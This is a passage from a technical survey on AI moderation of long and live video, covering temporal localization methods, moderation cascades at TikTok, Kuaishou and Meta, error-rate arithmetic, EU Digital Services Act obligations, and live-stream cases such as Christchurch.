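| 0.7 | 44.2% | 23.9% | 31.0% |

The detector usually got near the offensive segments but often missed their boundaries. Combining its predictions with those of separate text and sound models lowered F1 slightly at all three thresholds.

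These results are weak evidence of how well a detector would find sparse harm, because about 45% of the segments are offensive. The share is high because the researchers searched for hateful terms and kept only the videos that another model had predicted to be hateful. If the test videos have the same mix, a system that knew the segment boundaries and flagged every segment would score an F1 of about 62%, better than ActionFormer at any threshold. A detector that flagged segments as readily would produce mostly false alarms in an hour-long video with one ten-second beating.

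A larger dataset, *DeHate*, marks where hate occurs in 6,689 videos and separates explicit from implicit hate. It could help with training, but a developer would still need many hours of harmless video to measure false alarms.

### Learning from one label per video

Marking the harmful segments in a video takes much longer than labelling the whole video, so many systems learn from whole-video labels alone. The usual method is multiple-instance learning, which treats a video as a collection of segments. It assumes that a video labelled harmful contains at least one harmful segment, whose position is unknown, and that a video labelled harmless contains none.

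Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, applied this method to events such as robberies and road accidents. Their dataset, UCF-Crime, has 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours. They divide every video into the same number of segments, and a network $f$ gives each segment an anomaly score. Training compares an abnormal video, with segments $a_i$, to a normal one, with segments $n_i$, and minimizes

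$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \max_i f(a_i) + \max_i f(n_i)\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \left(f(a_i) - f(a_{i+1})\right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i f(a_i)$$

The first term is the ranking loss. If the highest score is 0.6 in the abnormal video and 0.3 in the normal one, this term is 0.7, and training raises the 0.6 and lowers the 0.3. The second term discourages sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments. The third keeps most scores low, since an anomaly usually takes up little of the video.

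The ranking loss favours the most conspicuous moment because it raises only the highest score in the abnormal video. That segment becomes even more likely to score highest next time, so training rarely raises the others' scores. *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes a video in which two men vandalize a car, but only the second moves much. The detector gave a high score to the part showing the second man and treated the part showing the first as normal. In another video, it gave a high score to smoke before an explosion, so it might also flag a smoking chimney.

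Lv, Yue and colleagues also train on the segments the detector is still unsure about. They sort these into two groups by their features and train the detector to separate them, in addition to the clear cases. On two datasets, this raised the AUC by more than 2 points over ordinary multiple-instance learning. They also measured AUC on the abnormal videos alone. Entirely normal videos contain no event to locate, so including them can hide poor localization.

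Dividing every video into the same number of segments is a problem for long videos. With 32 segments, each segment of an hour-long video lasts almost two minutes, and a ten-second beating fills less than a tenth of one. Lv, Yue and colleagues found that averaging features over coarse segments often dilutes subtle anomalies, so they trained on one-second segments.

Compositional harm violates the method's basic assumption. If someone labels the shop tour harmful, training will raise the score of one of its segments, even though no segment is harmful alone. The detector might learn that unlocked doors are harmful, and nothing in the training would teach it to connect the door with the keypad.

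In *MultiHateLoc*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted multiple-instance learning to hate detection, using pictures, sound and transcripts. Their method raises the scores of the top third of frames, rather than only the single highest score. They tested it on *HateMM* (2023), a dataset of 1,083 videos averaging 2.4 minutes, and on a second dataset, MultiHateClip. It reached a frame-level mAP of 0.645 on HateMM and 0.445 on MultiHateClip. An existing hate classifier, applied to one short window at a time, scored 0.596 and 0.420.

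On HateMM, adding the transcript raised the score from 0.621 to 0.645 when each sentence was matched to the moment someone said it. Without that matching, adding the transcript didn't help, and the score was 0.620.

The top third worked best of the four shares tested, but it suits short videos in which hate takes up much of the running time. A third of an average hateful video in HateMM is 51 seconds. A third of an hour-long video is 20 minutes, or 1,200 frames at one frame per second. If that video contained a single ten-second beating, training would teach the system that at least 1,190 harmless frames are harmful. A developer training on longer videos would need a much smaller share or more precise labels.

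### Using anomaly scores to guide a closer look

*Holmes-VAU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses precise labels again and adds a video-language model that explains the event. Annotators marked the start and end of each anomalous event in videos from UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary scenes from films, games and cameras. The researchers trained a scorer on these labels, and a sampler uses the scores to choose which frames the video-language model receives.

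The sampler keeps a running total

$$C(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (s_i + \tau)$$

where $s_i$ is the anomaly score of frame $i$ and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1. It picks frames at equal steps of this total instead of at equal steps of time. The total rises quickly where the scores are high, so suspicious stretches get more frames, while $\tau$ ensures that ordinary stretches still get some.

The scorer reached an AUC of 88.96% on UCF-Crime and an average precision of 87.68% on XD-Violence. VadCLIP, an earlier method that learns from whole-video labels, had scored 88.02% and 84.51%. Some of the gain may come from the better labels rather than the design. The explanations also matched the reference texts more closely with the sampler than with evenly spaced frames. Taking only the 16 highest-scoring frames gave worse explanations than even spacing, probably because it left out what happened around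 the event.

The paper's title refers to long-term understanding, but its source videos average only about three to four minutes. On an hour of footage at 25 frames per second, the default settings could easily miss the beating. If the scorer gives the beating 0.95 and everything else 0.05, a selection of 16 frames has a 31% chance of including any of it, compared with 4% for even spacing. The chance is still low because the 0.1 added to each of thousands of ordinary frames outweighs, in total, the high scores of a few. With 64 frames, the sampler would always include at least one frame of the beating, while even spacing would do so 18% of the time.

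### Scoring moments without training

A language model can also score each moment from a written definition of harm, which avoids the need for training videos. Sun, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training-Free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models*, built a system called LELA that does this for hate. Separate tools first turn the video into text: a transcript, a description of each image, any on-screen writing, a description of the music and a description of the action over several frames. LELA then follows these steps for each frame:

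1. It combines the transcript with each of the other four descriptions and has the language model summarize each pair.
2. The language model receives a definition of hateful content and explains what each summary implies.
3. It turns each explanation into a score from 0 to 1.
4. LELA keeps the highest of the four scores and flags the frame if that score exceeds 0.5.

With GPT-4o mini, LELA reached an AUC of 0.73 and an average precision of 0.68 on HateMM. (The main results table swaps these two numbers, but the tables comparing language models support this order.) About 82% of what LELA flagged was hateful, but it found only about 55% of the hateful material. That might be good enough to find extra material for reviewers, but LELA would miss too much to be the only check.

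Asking for a score directly gave an AUC of 56.5%. Adding the definition raised it to 65.8%, and adding the explanation as well raised it to 68.3%. The extra descriptions of pictures, on-screen text and music brought smaller gains, and those of on-screen text helped most.

LELA needs no labelled training videos, but it needs some labelled examples for choosing the threshold. Accuracy was 71% at a threshold of 0.5, but only 43% at 0.3 and 55% at 0.7. A developer who changes the language model or the policy should check the threshold again.

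LELA's average precision on HateMM is slightly higher than the mAP of *MultiHateLoc*, but its AUC is lower (0.73 against 0.80). The two studies may have prepared and divided the videos differently, so these results don't show which method is better. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a current one would probably do better with the same steps.

The number of calls LELA makes is a bigger obstacle for long video. If each summary, explanation and score takes a separate call, LELA makes 12 calls per frame, or 43,200 for an hour of video at one frame per second. Scoring ten-second segments instead would cut this to 4,320. LELA also scores each frame without comparing scenes minutes apart, so it can combine a picture with the speech over it but can't connect the keypad with the back door.

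### Models that answer with timestamps

A detector trained on fixed categories needs retraining when a platform adds a category. Wu and colleagues distinguish detecting predefined actions from moment retrieval, in which the user instead describes an event in words and the model returns the matching segment. Some video-language models can now do this by writing the segment's start and end times as text.

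*TimeLens2* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained models to return as many intervals as the evidence requires. Its main training set has 93,232 examples from 23,793 videos, and 12,091 of the examples have more than one interval. To make the labels, models first described the video and proposed an event with rough times. Two other models then located the event independently, and the researchers kept the example only if the answers overlapped with a tIoU above 0.9. After a check that the footage matched the description, another model adjusted the start and end using the three seconds on either side of each.

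Part of the gain came from changing how reinforcement learning scores a near miss. If the true scene lasts from 600 to 610 seconds, a prediction of 610 to 620 has a tIoU of zero, and so does one that is 20 minutes away. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second reward,

$$R_{TW} = \exp\left(-\frac{W}{|G| + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $|G|$ is the total length of the true intervals and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. $W$ is the average distance in time by which the predicted seconds would have to move to match the true ones. The near miss has to move 10 seconds and scores 0.37, while the distant one scores practically zero, so the model can learn that it was close.

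The table shows average tIoU on two benchmarks, one with long videos and one that gives the model a question instead of a description.

| Model | Long videos (VUE-TR-V2) | Questions (MomentSeeker) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.5% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.7% | not tested |
| TimeLens2-8B | 47.7% | 28.5% |

A small specialized model can thus beat much larger general ones, at least those available in July 2026. In one example, TimeLens2 found a brief event near the 79th minute of a 94-minute video. In another, it returned all five moments that matched the query and no others.

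This is the most promising evidence for long video, but these benchmarks don't test safety. Their queries name particular content, while a policy question is general, and the drop in scores on questions suggests that less literal requests are harder. Average tIoU measures overlap with content that is in the video, so it doesn't show how often the model would report an interval in a harmless video. A developer who runs a separate search for each item in a policy would need to measure how many false intervals the searches produce over an hour of harmless video.

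### Several intervals and what connects them

An answer that locates compositional harm must give a set of intervals and state how they fit together. The shop tour's three 10-second scenes are at 4:00, 31:00 and 52:00. The table shows scores for five possible answers, each calculated by comparing all the predicted seconds with all the true ones.

| Answer | tIoU | What a reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|
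| One span from 4:00 to 52:10 | 0.01 | All three scenes, within 48 minutes of footage |
| The keypad only | 0.33 | One harmless-looking scene |
| All three scenes, each 5 seconds late | 0.33 | Half of every scene |
| The keypad and the back door | 0.67 | The protection and the way in, but not the timing |
| All three scenes, exactly | 1.00 | All the evidence, but no explanation |

An answer that finds every scene slightly late can get the same tIoU as one that misses two scenes completely. A less complete answer can even score higher. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a prediction that covers only one of two moments scores 0.50, while one that overlaps with both scores 0.43.

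Their added reward works better here. On the shop tour, it gives 0.85 for predicting the three late scenes and almost nothing for predicting the keypad alone. Predicting the keypad and back door together also scores almost nothing, because some of the predicted time would have to move more than 20 minutes to cover the shift change. This is a harsh measure of partial success, but it pushes a model to find every scene.

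Overlap scores don't measure the last missing part, which is how the intervals relate to each other. A useful answer for the burglary version would give the three intervals, state what they make possible together, and mark the narrator's invitation to steal. The uploader can then dispute the explanation as well as the times, for example by pointing to when a consultant locks the door.

The relation also matters when a platform wants to edit the video. Cutting the beating from the street interviews removes the harm, but cutting the keypad from the shop tour leaves the shift change and the open door, which may still be enough to help a burglar. A list of intervals doesn't show which cuts would make the video acceptable, so the moderator has to judge the edited video again.

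No published benchmark appears to score both the full set of scenes and the harmful relation between them. *TimeLens2* scores sets of intervals, but not what they mean together. *Holmes-VAU* has separate event boundaries and a written analysis of the whole video, but scores the analysis by comparing its wording with a reference text. The benchmark of compositional harm by Wang, Zhu and colleagues scores the verdict and the reasoning, but the score doesn't depend on whether the model gives the right times.

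*THVL-Bench* has the tags "temporal-localization" and "multimodal-safety", but its card lists the task as video classification, and nobody appears to have published a paper explaining how its creators made or scored the labels. Without that explanation, a developer can't use it as evidence that a system locates compositional harm.

A developer can still score the parts separately. One score could be the share of necessary scenes that the answer overlaps with a tIoU of at least 0.3. The developer could also count unnecessary intervals. An answer that marks the three late scenes would then score 3 out of 3, and one that marks only the keypad would score 1 out of 3. People could judge separately whether the stated relation is correct and whether the marked scenes support it.

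## Moderating long uploaded videos

A large platform can't afford to run its most capable model on every second of every upload, or to have people watch it all. Platforms therefore usually moderate in a cascade, a series of stages in which each stage costs more per video than the last and handles fewer videos. The usual order is matching against known material, a cheap filter on everything else, a stronger model on what the filter passes on, human review and, if the uploader objects, an appeal.

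Matching detects copies of known footage, so it can't find harm in new footage. It relies on fingerprints, short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a video. To find a known clip inside an hour of other footage, the system must fingerprint short stretches as well as the whole file.

A new harmful video has to get through every later stage before the platform acts on it. If stage $i$ passes on a share $r_i$ of the harmful videos that reach it, the recall of the cascade is

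$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

If each of three stages keeps 90% of the harmful videos that reach it, together they keep 73%. False alarms also shrink with each stage, which is the purpose of the design. The table shows how each stage can miss harm in a long video.

| Stage | How it can lose sparse harm | How it can lose compositional harm |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The footage is new | No single scene is known harmful material |
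| Cheap filter | It takes too few frames or averages their scores | It judges frames or scenes singly |
| Stronger model | The event falls between its frames | It receives only some of the scenes, or doesn't connect them |
| Human review | The reviewer skims and has no time to go to | The reviewer sees one scene without the others |

The low-compute filter is the biggest risk for missing compositional harm. In the viewer study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, people who saw the scenes separately found harm in only 2.5% of the harmful silent videos. A filter that judged scenes separately, as well as those viewers did, would send 25 of 1,000 such videos to the next model. If that model caught 44.3% of them, the best recall among the existing models tested on that benchmark, the cascade would catch 11 of the 1,000.

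### TikTok's cascade

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses in production. The first stage, the router, has a bank of high-risk "seed" videos selected by annotators or a clustering algorithm. It turns each new upload into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content, and sends the upload to the next stage if its embedding is close to a seed's. The router needs no labelled training data, and the platform can adapt it to a new kind of violation by adding seeds.

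The router drops 97.5% of uploads. The rest go to a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, which receives visual features from the video and a question about the policy and answers yes or no. The system converts the model's raw scores for the two answers, $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, into a probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}$$

so that the platform can choose how sure the model must be before it acts.

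On 50,000 videos sampled from the router's output, the model reached an F1 of 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional classifier. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos on average, and adding the model improved precision by 19%. Wang, Shi and colleagues say the system needs 1.5% of the computing that running the model on every upload would take. They don't explain why this is lower than 2.5%, the share of uploads the model has to process.

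None of these results shows how many violations the router discards. All 50,000 videos had already passed it, so any violations it dropped couldn't lower the F1. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the router can cause missed detections. People would have to review a sample of the discarded 97.5% to estimate how many.

The system was built for short videos, and the paper doesn't give their lengths. A router that made one embedding for the hour of street interviews would probably place it near other street interviews and far from any seed that shows a beating. Embedding each ten-second segment separately would help, but it would also weaken the filter. If 2.5% of harmless segments matched a seed, an hour would contain nine of them on average, and almost every hour-long video would have at least one. The filter would then save little unless it passed on only the matching segments. In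 that case, the stronger model would receive all three scenes of the shop tour only if a keypad, a shift change and an open door each resembled a seed.

### KuaiMod and viewers' reactions

The Chinese platform Kuaishou also uses evidence from viewers. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform's system, KuaiMod, which gives a 7-billion-parameter model several frames, the title and description, any on-screen text, a transcript and the 20 most popular comments. The model first describes the frames and checks the text for explicit violations. It uses the comments only if these steps are inconclusive.

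Comments could help detect compositional harm, because a viewer who has connected the scenes may explain the connection and give timestamps. But a new upload has no comments, so this evidence is available only after people have watched the video.

Lu and colleagues tested KuaiMod on 1,000 videos, of which 422 were harmful. It caught 84.6% of the harmful videos, and 97.0% of its flags were right. GPT-4o, asked only whether each video broke the rules, caught 73.4%, and 83.5% of its flags were right. The test was probably much easier than ordinary moderation, because the harmful videos were among the most reported, most disliked or most harshly criticized uploads, while the harmless ones came from a manually reviewed queue of high-quality videos that nobody had reported. A model that reads comments might tell many of them apart without understanding the footage.

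In production, KuaiMod processes an average of 600,000 videos a day on 48 graphics cards. Its measured speed of 6.81 videos a second comes to about 588,000 a day, so it has no spare capacity. If one minute of a long video took as much computing as one short video, the same cards could handle only about 9,800 hour-long uploads a day.

In the live test, the model judged only videos with more than five user reports, and Kuaishou stopped promoting those the model found in violation. The rate of user reports fell by 24% in one part of the service and 19% in another, while the number of daily users barely changed. This is good evidence that KuaiMod can act on videos that viewers already object to. The test didn't measure how many harmful videos went unreported or how many harmless ones lost promotion. Lu and colleagues also don't give the lengths of the videos.

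### SafeWatch and one frame per event

Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, built a moderator that follows whatever written policy a platform gives it. It works in four steps:

1. A small network cuts the video into events, and the system takes one frame from each.
2. The model encodes each item of the policy separately, so that an item's place in the list has little effect on how much attention it gets.
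3. For each item, the model keeps the visual tokens most relevant to that item and discards the rest.
4. The model describes the video, gives a yes or no for each of six categories of harm and explains its answers.

The second step matters for platforms with long policies. In the model that SafeWatch is based on, later policy items received much less attention than earlier ones. The correlation between an item's position and the attention it received was −0.90, compared with −0.09 in SafeWatch.

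On the real videos in its test set, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy across the six categories, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o, and took 3.9 seconds per video. Discarding up to 90% of the visual tokens lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, but discarding 99% cut it to 55.9%. The test videos average 61 seconds and about seven events. The longest video in the full collection is 90 minutes long, but Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy by length or any results from production.

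Taking one frame per event, like scene-change selection, works better for the beating in the street interviews than for the shop tour, which has no cuts. Chen and colleagues trained the network on the output of a tool that finds cuts between shots, after people had corrected it, mostly by merging shots. If the network divided the tour into a handful of events, probably none of the selected frames would come from the three scenes. Even if a frame did show the keypad, the third step might discard the keypad's tokens, because a keypad on a wall has no obvious connection to a rule about violence or theft.

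### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a moderator with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong about most of the videos it flags, because harmless videos vastly outnumber harmful ones. If a share $\pi$ of videos is harmful, and the moderator has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose 1,000 of a million uploads are harmful, and a moderator has a recall of 44.3% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 443 of the harmful videos and misses the other 557. It also flags 9,990 harmless videos, so only about 4% of its flags are correct.

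If KuaiMod kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on the million uploads, its precision would also fall to about 4%, from 97% in its own test. In that test, 42% of the videos were harmful, and it wrongly flagged 11 of the 578 harmless ones, or 1.9%. Among the million uploads, it would flag 846 harmful videos and about 19,000 harmless ones.

A second model and human reviewers can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the second model keeps the flag on 80% of the harmful videos that reach it and 10% of the harmless ones, and reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 3% of the false ones.

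| After | Harmful videos still flagged | Harmless videos still flagged | Flags that are right | Harmful videos lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 443 | 9,990 | 4% | 557 |
| Second model | 354 | 999 | 26% | 646 |
| Human review | 337 | 30 | 92% | 663 |

Precision rises from 4% to 92%, but recall falls from 44% to 34%. Most of the loss happens at the first stage, so improving the later stages can't raise recall much.

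The second model may also help less than this, because a model similar to the first is likely to make the same mistakes. If it left half of the wrongly flagged harmless videos flagged, instead of a tenth, only 7% of the flags reaching reviewers would be correct. A second stage is more useful if it has different evidence, such as more frames, the sound or the rest of the video.

Platforms' published figures can hide both missed violations and mistaken removals. In *How technology detects violations* (2023), Meta says that for most categories its technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before anyone reports it. This figure leaves out harmful videos that neither Meta nor its users noticed, so it doesn't measure recall. Mistaken removals can also look rarer than they are when they are measured against all content. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta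 puts removals for policy violations at less than 1% of all content and mistaken removals at less than 0.1%. If the true figures were close to those limits, about one removal in ten would have been a mistake. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta describes its rate of mistakes as steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives more than doubled.

### What a reviewer needs

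If the 1,353 videos that reach reviewers in the example are each an hour long, watching them in full takes 1,353 hours. A reviewer of the shop tour could instead watch only the three scenes and the 30 seconds before and after each, a total of three and a half minutes. At that rate, all 1,353 videos would take about 79 hours.

The time saved could let a platform do without the second model. Reviewing all 10,433 flags from the first model would take about 609 hours at three and a half minutes each. If reviewers were as accurate with clips as with whole videos, they would catch 421 harmful videos instead of 337, but they would also wrongly uphold about 300 flags instead of 30.

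For compositional harm, the reviewer's file also has to say what connects the intervals, because someone who receives three unexplained clips may not guess.

An annotation in SafeWatch's dataset has a useful format. It divides surveillance footage of a bicycle theft into four events, each with its times, a description, any labels and an explanation. In the second event, from 0:14 to 0:36, a man walks slowly past the parked bicycle and looks around. This event has no harm label, but the annotation includes the explanation that he may be preparing to steal something. The theft begins in the third event. A file that listed only labelled events would leave out this earlier behaviour, which helps to show that he isn't collecting his own bicycle.

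The reviewer also needs any context that might excuse the video, such as the security consultant's return to the back door at 55:00. A system that gathers only suspicious scenes will omit that passage, and the reviewer may then confidently uphold a wrong flag. The system should search separately for innocent explanations in the title and description, the introduction, the speech during and after the flagged scenes, and the account's history.

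The file should also record what the system checked. "No excuse found" is weak evidence if the system checked only the transcript, because the consultant might lock the door without saying anything. For the same reason, the reviewer should be able to open the full video at any marked time.

### Meta's shift from people to AI

Meta is moving much of this work from people to AI. On 19 March, it said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would switch an area of enforcement to AI only after the new system had consistently beaten the existing one in every test. People would still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most complex and consequential decisions. The same day, Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that Meta would soon cut back on the outside companies that supply human moderators. By June,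 AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

Meta told the Guardian in November that, in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than humans when acting against violating content, and found 10% more violations. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* had earlier attributed the same figures to internal tests, citing the Financial Times.

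*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes a very different account that employees gave the Guardian. They said that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and pointed out that people can appeal.

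Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy on the hardest cases gets worse. Suppose 95% of cases are easy and 5% are hard. People misjudge 4% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 4.3%. An AI system that misjudges 3% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones has an overall error rate of 3.75%. It makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but is almost twice as likely as a person to get a hard case wrong.

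These numbers are invented, and neither side's evidence settles what happened. Meta has not published a breakdown of its 13% figure by language, type of content or difficulty. The employees describe cases they know about, which may not be typical, and they give no error rates. Some may also have reason to resent the staff cuts. But an average is least informative about the kind of case they describe, which includes compositional harm in a long video.

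Meta's more specific results don't cover harm spread across a long video either. In early tests, its AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had caught. These gains are impressive, but the tasks seldom require connecting scenes many minutes apart.

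Meta's use of AI to shorten review queues may matter more for long video. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta has used language models to remove items from the queue when it is sure they break no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but a model that judges scenes separately could wrongly remove the shop tour from the queue because each scene looks harmless on its own. No reviewer would then see the video unless a user reported it again.

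### Appeals and the law

An uploader's appeal can reverse a wrong removal, but only if somebody examines the case properly. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to AI. Meta had said in March that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both statements can be true if many appeals end before a person reviews them.

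The European Union's Digital Services Act allows a platform to remove a video automatically, but Article 17 generally requires the platform to give the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on and any use of automated means to detect the video or make the decision, and it must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. The Act doesn't mention timestamps, but if a platform has the times of three scenes, a statement that omits them is hardly precise.

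Under Article 20, uploaders have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. People who reported a video can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up, so someone who spotted a harmful connection that the platform missed can challenge the decision. Small companies are generally exempt from this article. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the uploader or the person who reported the video go to a certified dispute-settlement body, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

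The Act also requires some of the accuracy figures that Meta's average leaves out. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and Article 42 requires the largest ones to break these down by official EU language. Neither article requires a breakdown by video length, so a platform could comply without revealing that its system works on one-minute clips but fails on hour-long recordings.

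## Moderating live video

A moderator of live video has to act before the video is finished. If the security consultant's version of the shop tour is streamed live, the moderator has to decide at 52:00, when the tour may look exactly like one made for burglars. The consultant doesn't return to lock the back door until three minutes later.

In symbols, if $x_{1:t}$ is the footage up to time $t$ and $\delta$ is the moderator's decision rule, the action at that time is

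$$a_t = \delta(x_{1:t})$$

Two streams that are identical up to time $t$ get the same action at $t$, even if they end differently. A better model can't remove this limit. Harm can also be more urgent in live video than in a recording, because a viewer of the live tour learns that the door is open now.

### Waiting, warning, asking a person or cutting the stream

A live moderator can use the same kind of cascade as a moderator of uploads, but the stream continues while each stage runs. At every moment, the system has four options.

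| Action | What it achieves | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Collects more evidence | Real harm continues, and more people see it |
| Warn the streamer | May end the violation without ending the stream | Interrupts a harmless stream, or alerts someone who ignores the warning |
| Send to a person | Gets a better judgement | Real harm continues while the stream is in the queue |
| Cut the stream | Ends the broadcast at once | Silences a harmless streamer, or cuts off viewers who were getting help |

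The right choice depends on how quickly a person can respond. Suppose that wrongly cutting a stream costs 100 units, a minute of real harm costs 10 and a review costs 1. If the stream is harmful with probability $p$ and a reviewer needs $m$ minutes to decide, sending it to the reviewer is cheaper than cutting it at once when

$$10\,p\,m + 1 < 100\,(1 - p)$$

If a reviewer decides in 2 minutes, the system should cut the stream itself only if $p$ is above 0.825. With a 20-minute queue, that threshold falls to 0.33. The values assigned to the harms are invented, and the formula assumes the reviewer is always right, but the example shows that a platform with too few reviewers has to choose between more wrongful cuts and longer harm. Each minute of a shooting would do far more harm, so the system should cut on weaker evidence.

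### False alarms per hour of stream

A system that makes one decision every 5 seconds makes 720 an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, it raises

$$720 \times 0.01 = 7.2$$

false alarms per stream-hour. If the errors are independent, fewer than one harmless hour in a thousand passes without an alarm.

A platform with 10,000 simultaneous streams would get 72,000 false alarms an hour. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 600 people working without a break. If one stream showed a real beating, its alarm would be mixed in with that hour's 72,000 false ones. To reach one false alarm per 100 stream-hours, the system could make only one such error in every 72,000 decisions.

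If errors are independent, requiring two alarms in a row cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.07 per stream-hour, or one every 14 hours. The rule delays each true alarm by only 5 seconds. As with the three-frame vote on recorded video, the benefit shrinks when errors come in runs. If half of all false alarms are followed by another, the system still raises 3.6 false alarms per stream-hour.

Requiring two alarms also lowers recall. If the system has an independent 60% chance of detecting harm in each harmful window, a beating that fills two windows has an 84% chance of causing at least one alarm but only a 36% chance of causing two. A punch that falls within one window cannot cause two.

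### Windows, memory and slow build-up

Most live systems judge a rolling window of the last few seconds of footage, which moves forward at regular steps. If each window lasts $w$ seconds and a new one starts every $g$ seconds, any event of up to $w - g$ seconds fits entirely inside at least one window. Five-second windows that start every 5 seconds can split even a one-second punch across two windows. Ten-second windows at the same step fully contain any event of up to 5 seconds, but they use twice as many frames. They also overlap, so one misleading moment can trigger two alarms in a row and defeat a rule that filters out false alarms by requiring two consecutive ones.

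Even a longer window can't contain days of escalating abuse, so the system needs some memory, such as a short written summary that it updates after every window. Like the notes and memories for recorded video, a summary can leave out a detail that matters later. It can also make abuse look normal, because if "the others are hitting him" has been in the summary for six hours, another blow doesn't change the summary.

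A running total can catch this kind of build-up. Cumulative-sum control, a method from industrial quality control, computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - c)$$

where $s_t$ is the harm score of the latest window and $c$ is an allowance for ordinary footage. Suppose $c$ is 0.10. A normal stream with an average score of 0.05 keeps returning to zero. A stream that averages 0.15 gains 36 points an hour and passes a threshold of 20 after 33 minutes, even if no single window looks alarming. But a ten-second beating with a score of 0.95 adds only 1.7 points, so the system needs a separate rule for sudden harm. A legitimate boxing channel could also pass the threshold every night.

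| Method | Delay it adds | Slow build-up it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | Up to one step, plus processing time | Anything that shows only over a longer period |
| Running summary | Time to write each summary | Changes that the summary omits or treats as normal |
| Two alarms in a row | One step, here 5 seconds | Incidents 20 minutes apart |
| Running total | 33 minutes in the example | Scenes that don't raise the score, as in the shop tour |

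### A sudden attack and twelve days of abuse

On 15 March 2019, a gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast part of the attack on Facebook for about 17 minutes. Facebook said afterwards that its automatic systems hadn't flagged the video and that the first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended.

A system that checks one window every 5 seconds would check 204 windows in 17 minutes. Waiting for a second alarm would have added almost no delay, so the decisive failure was in detection. But better detection can also produce more false alarms, because streamed shooting games can resemble a real attack. Facebook warned that if its systems flagged thousands of videos of streamed games, reviewers could miss a real attack.

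The death of Raphaël Graven, a French streamer known as Jean Pormanove, shows the opposite problem. He died in August 2025 during a broadcast on the platform Kick that had run for almost 12 days, according to *Ha valaki élő adásban hal meg, kié a felelősség?* (Horváth, 2026). *Haftstrafen nach Tod eines Streamers in Frankreich* (2026), from the German broadcaster n-tv, reports that he was insulted, mistreated and choked on camera over two weeks.

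In August 2026, a court in Nice gave two other streamers suspended prison sentences for violence against him and for incitement to hatred, as CP24's *French men get suspended jail sentences over livestreamed death* (2026) reports. Prosecutors didn't accuse them of killing him. He died while the group slept, probably because of poor health and a weak heart.

The men said that the violence was scripted and partly staged, and that Graven had agreed to all of it. Graven had told police the same before he died. The court acquitted the men of exploiting his psychological frailty but still convicted them of violence. A moderator therefore doesn't always have to work out whether a scene is staged, which may be impossible to tell from the video. A platform can ban choking someone on a stream whether or not that person agrees.

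Some of the harm in this case was visible within seconds, so it isn't a pure example of compositional harm. But a reviewer who saw only one clip might have accepted that it was a prank, and would probably have judged it differently alongside a list of every similar incident from the previous week. The system should therefore keep such a list, and it shouldn't stop sending alarms about a stream just because someone once cleared it.

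The length of the broadcast makes such a list hard to compile. Three hundred hours contain 216,000 five-second windows, and a 1% false-alarm rate would add 2,160 false incidents to the real ones. A reviewer can't check them all, so the system has to group repeated alarms and show typical clips from each group.

### Warning at the right moment

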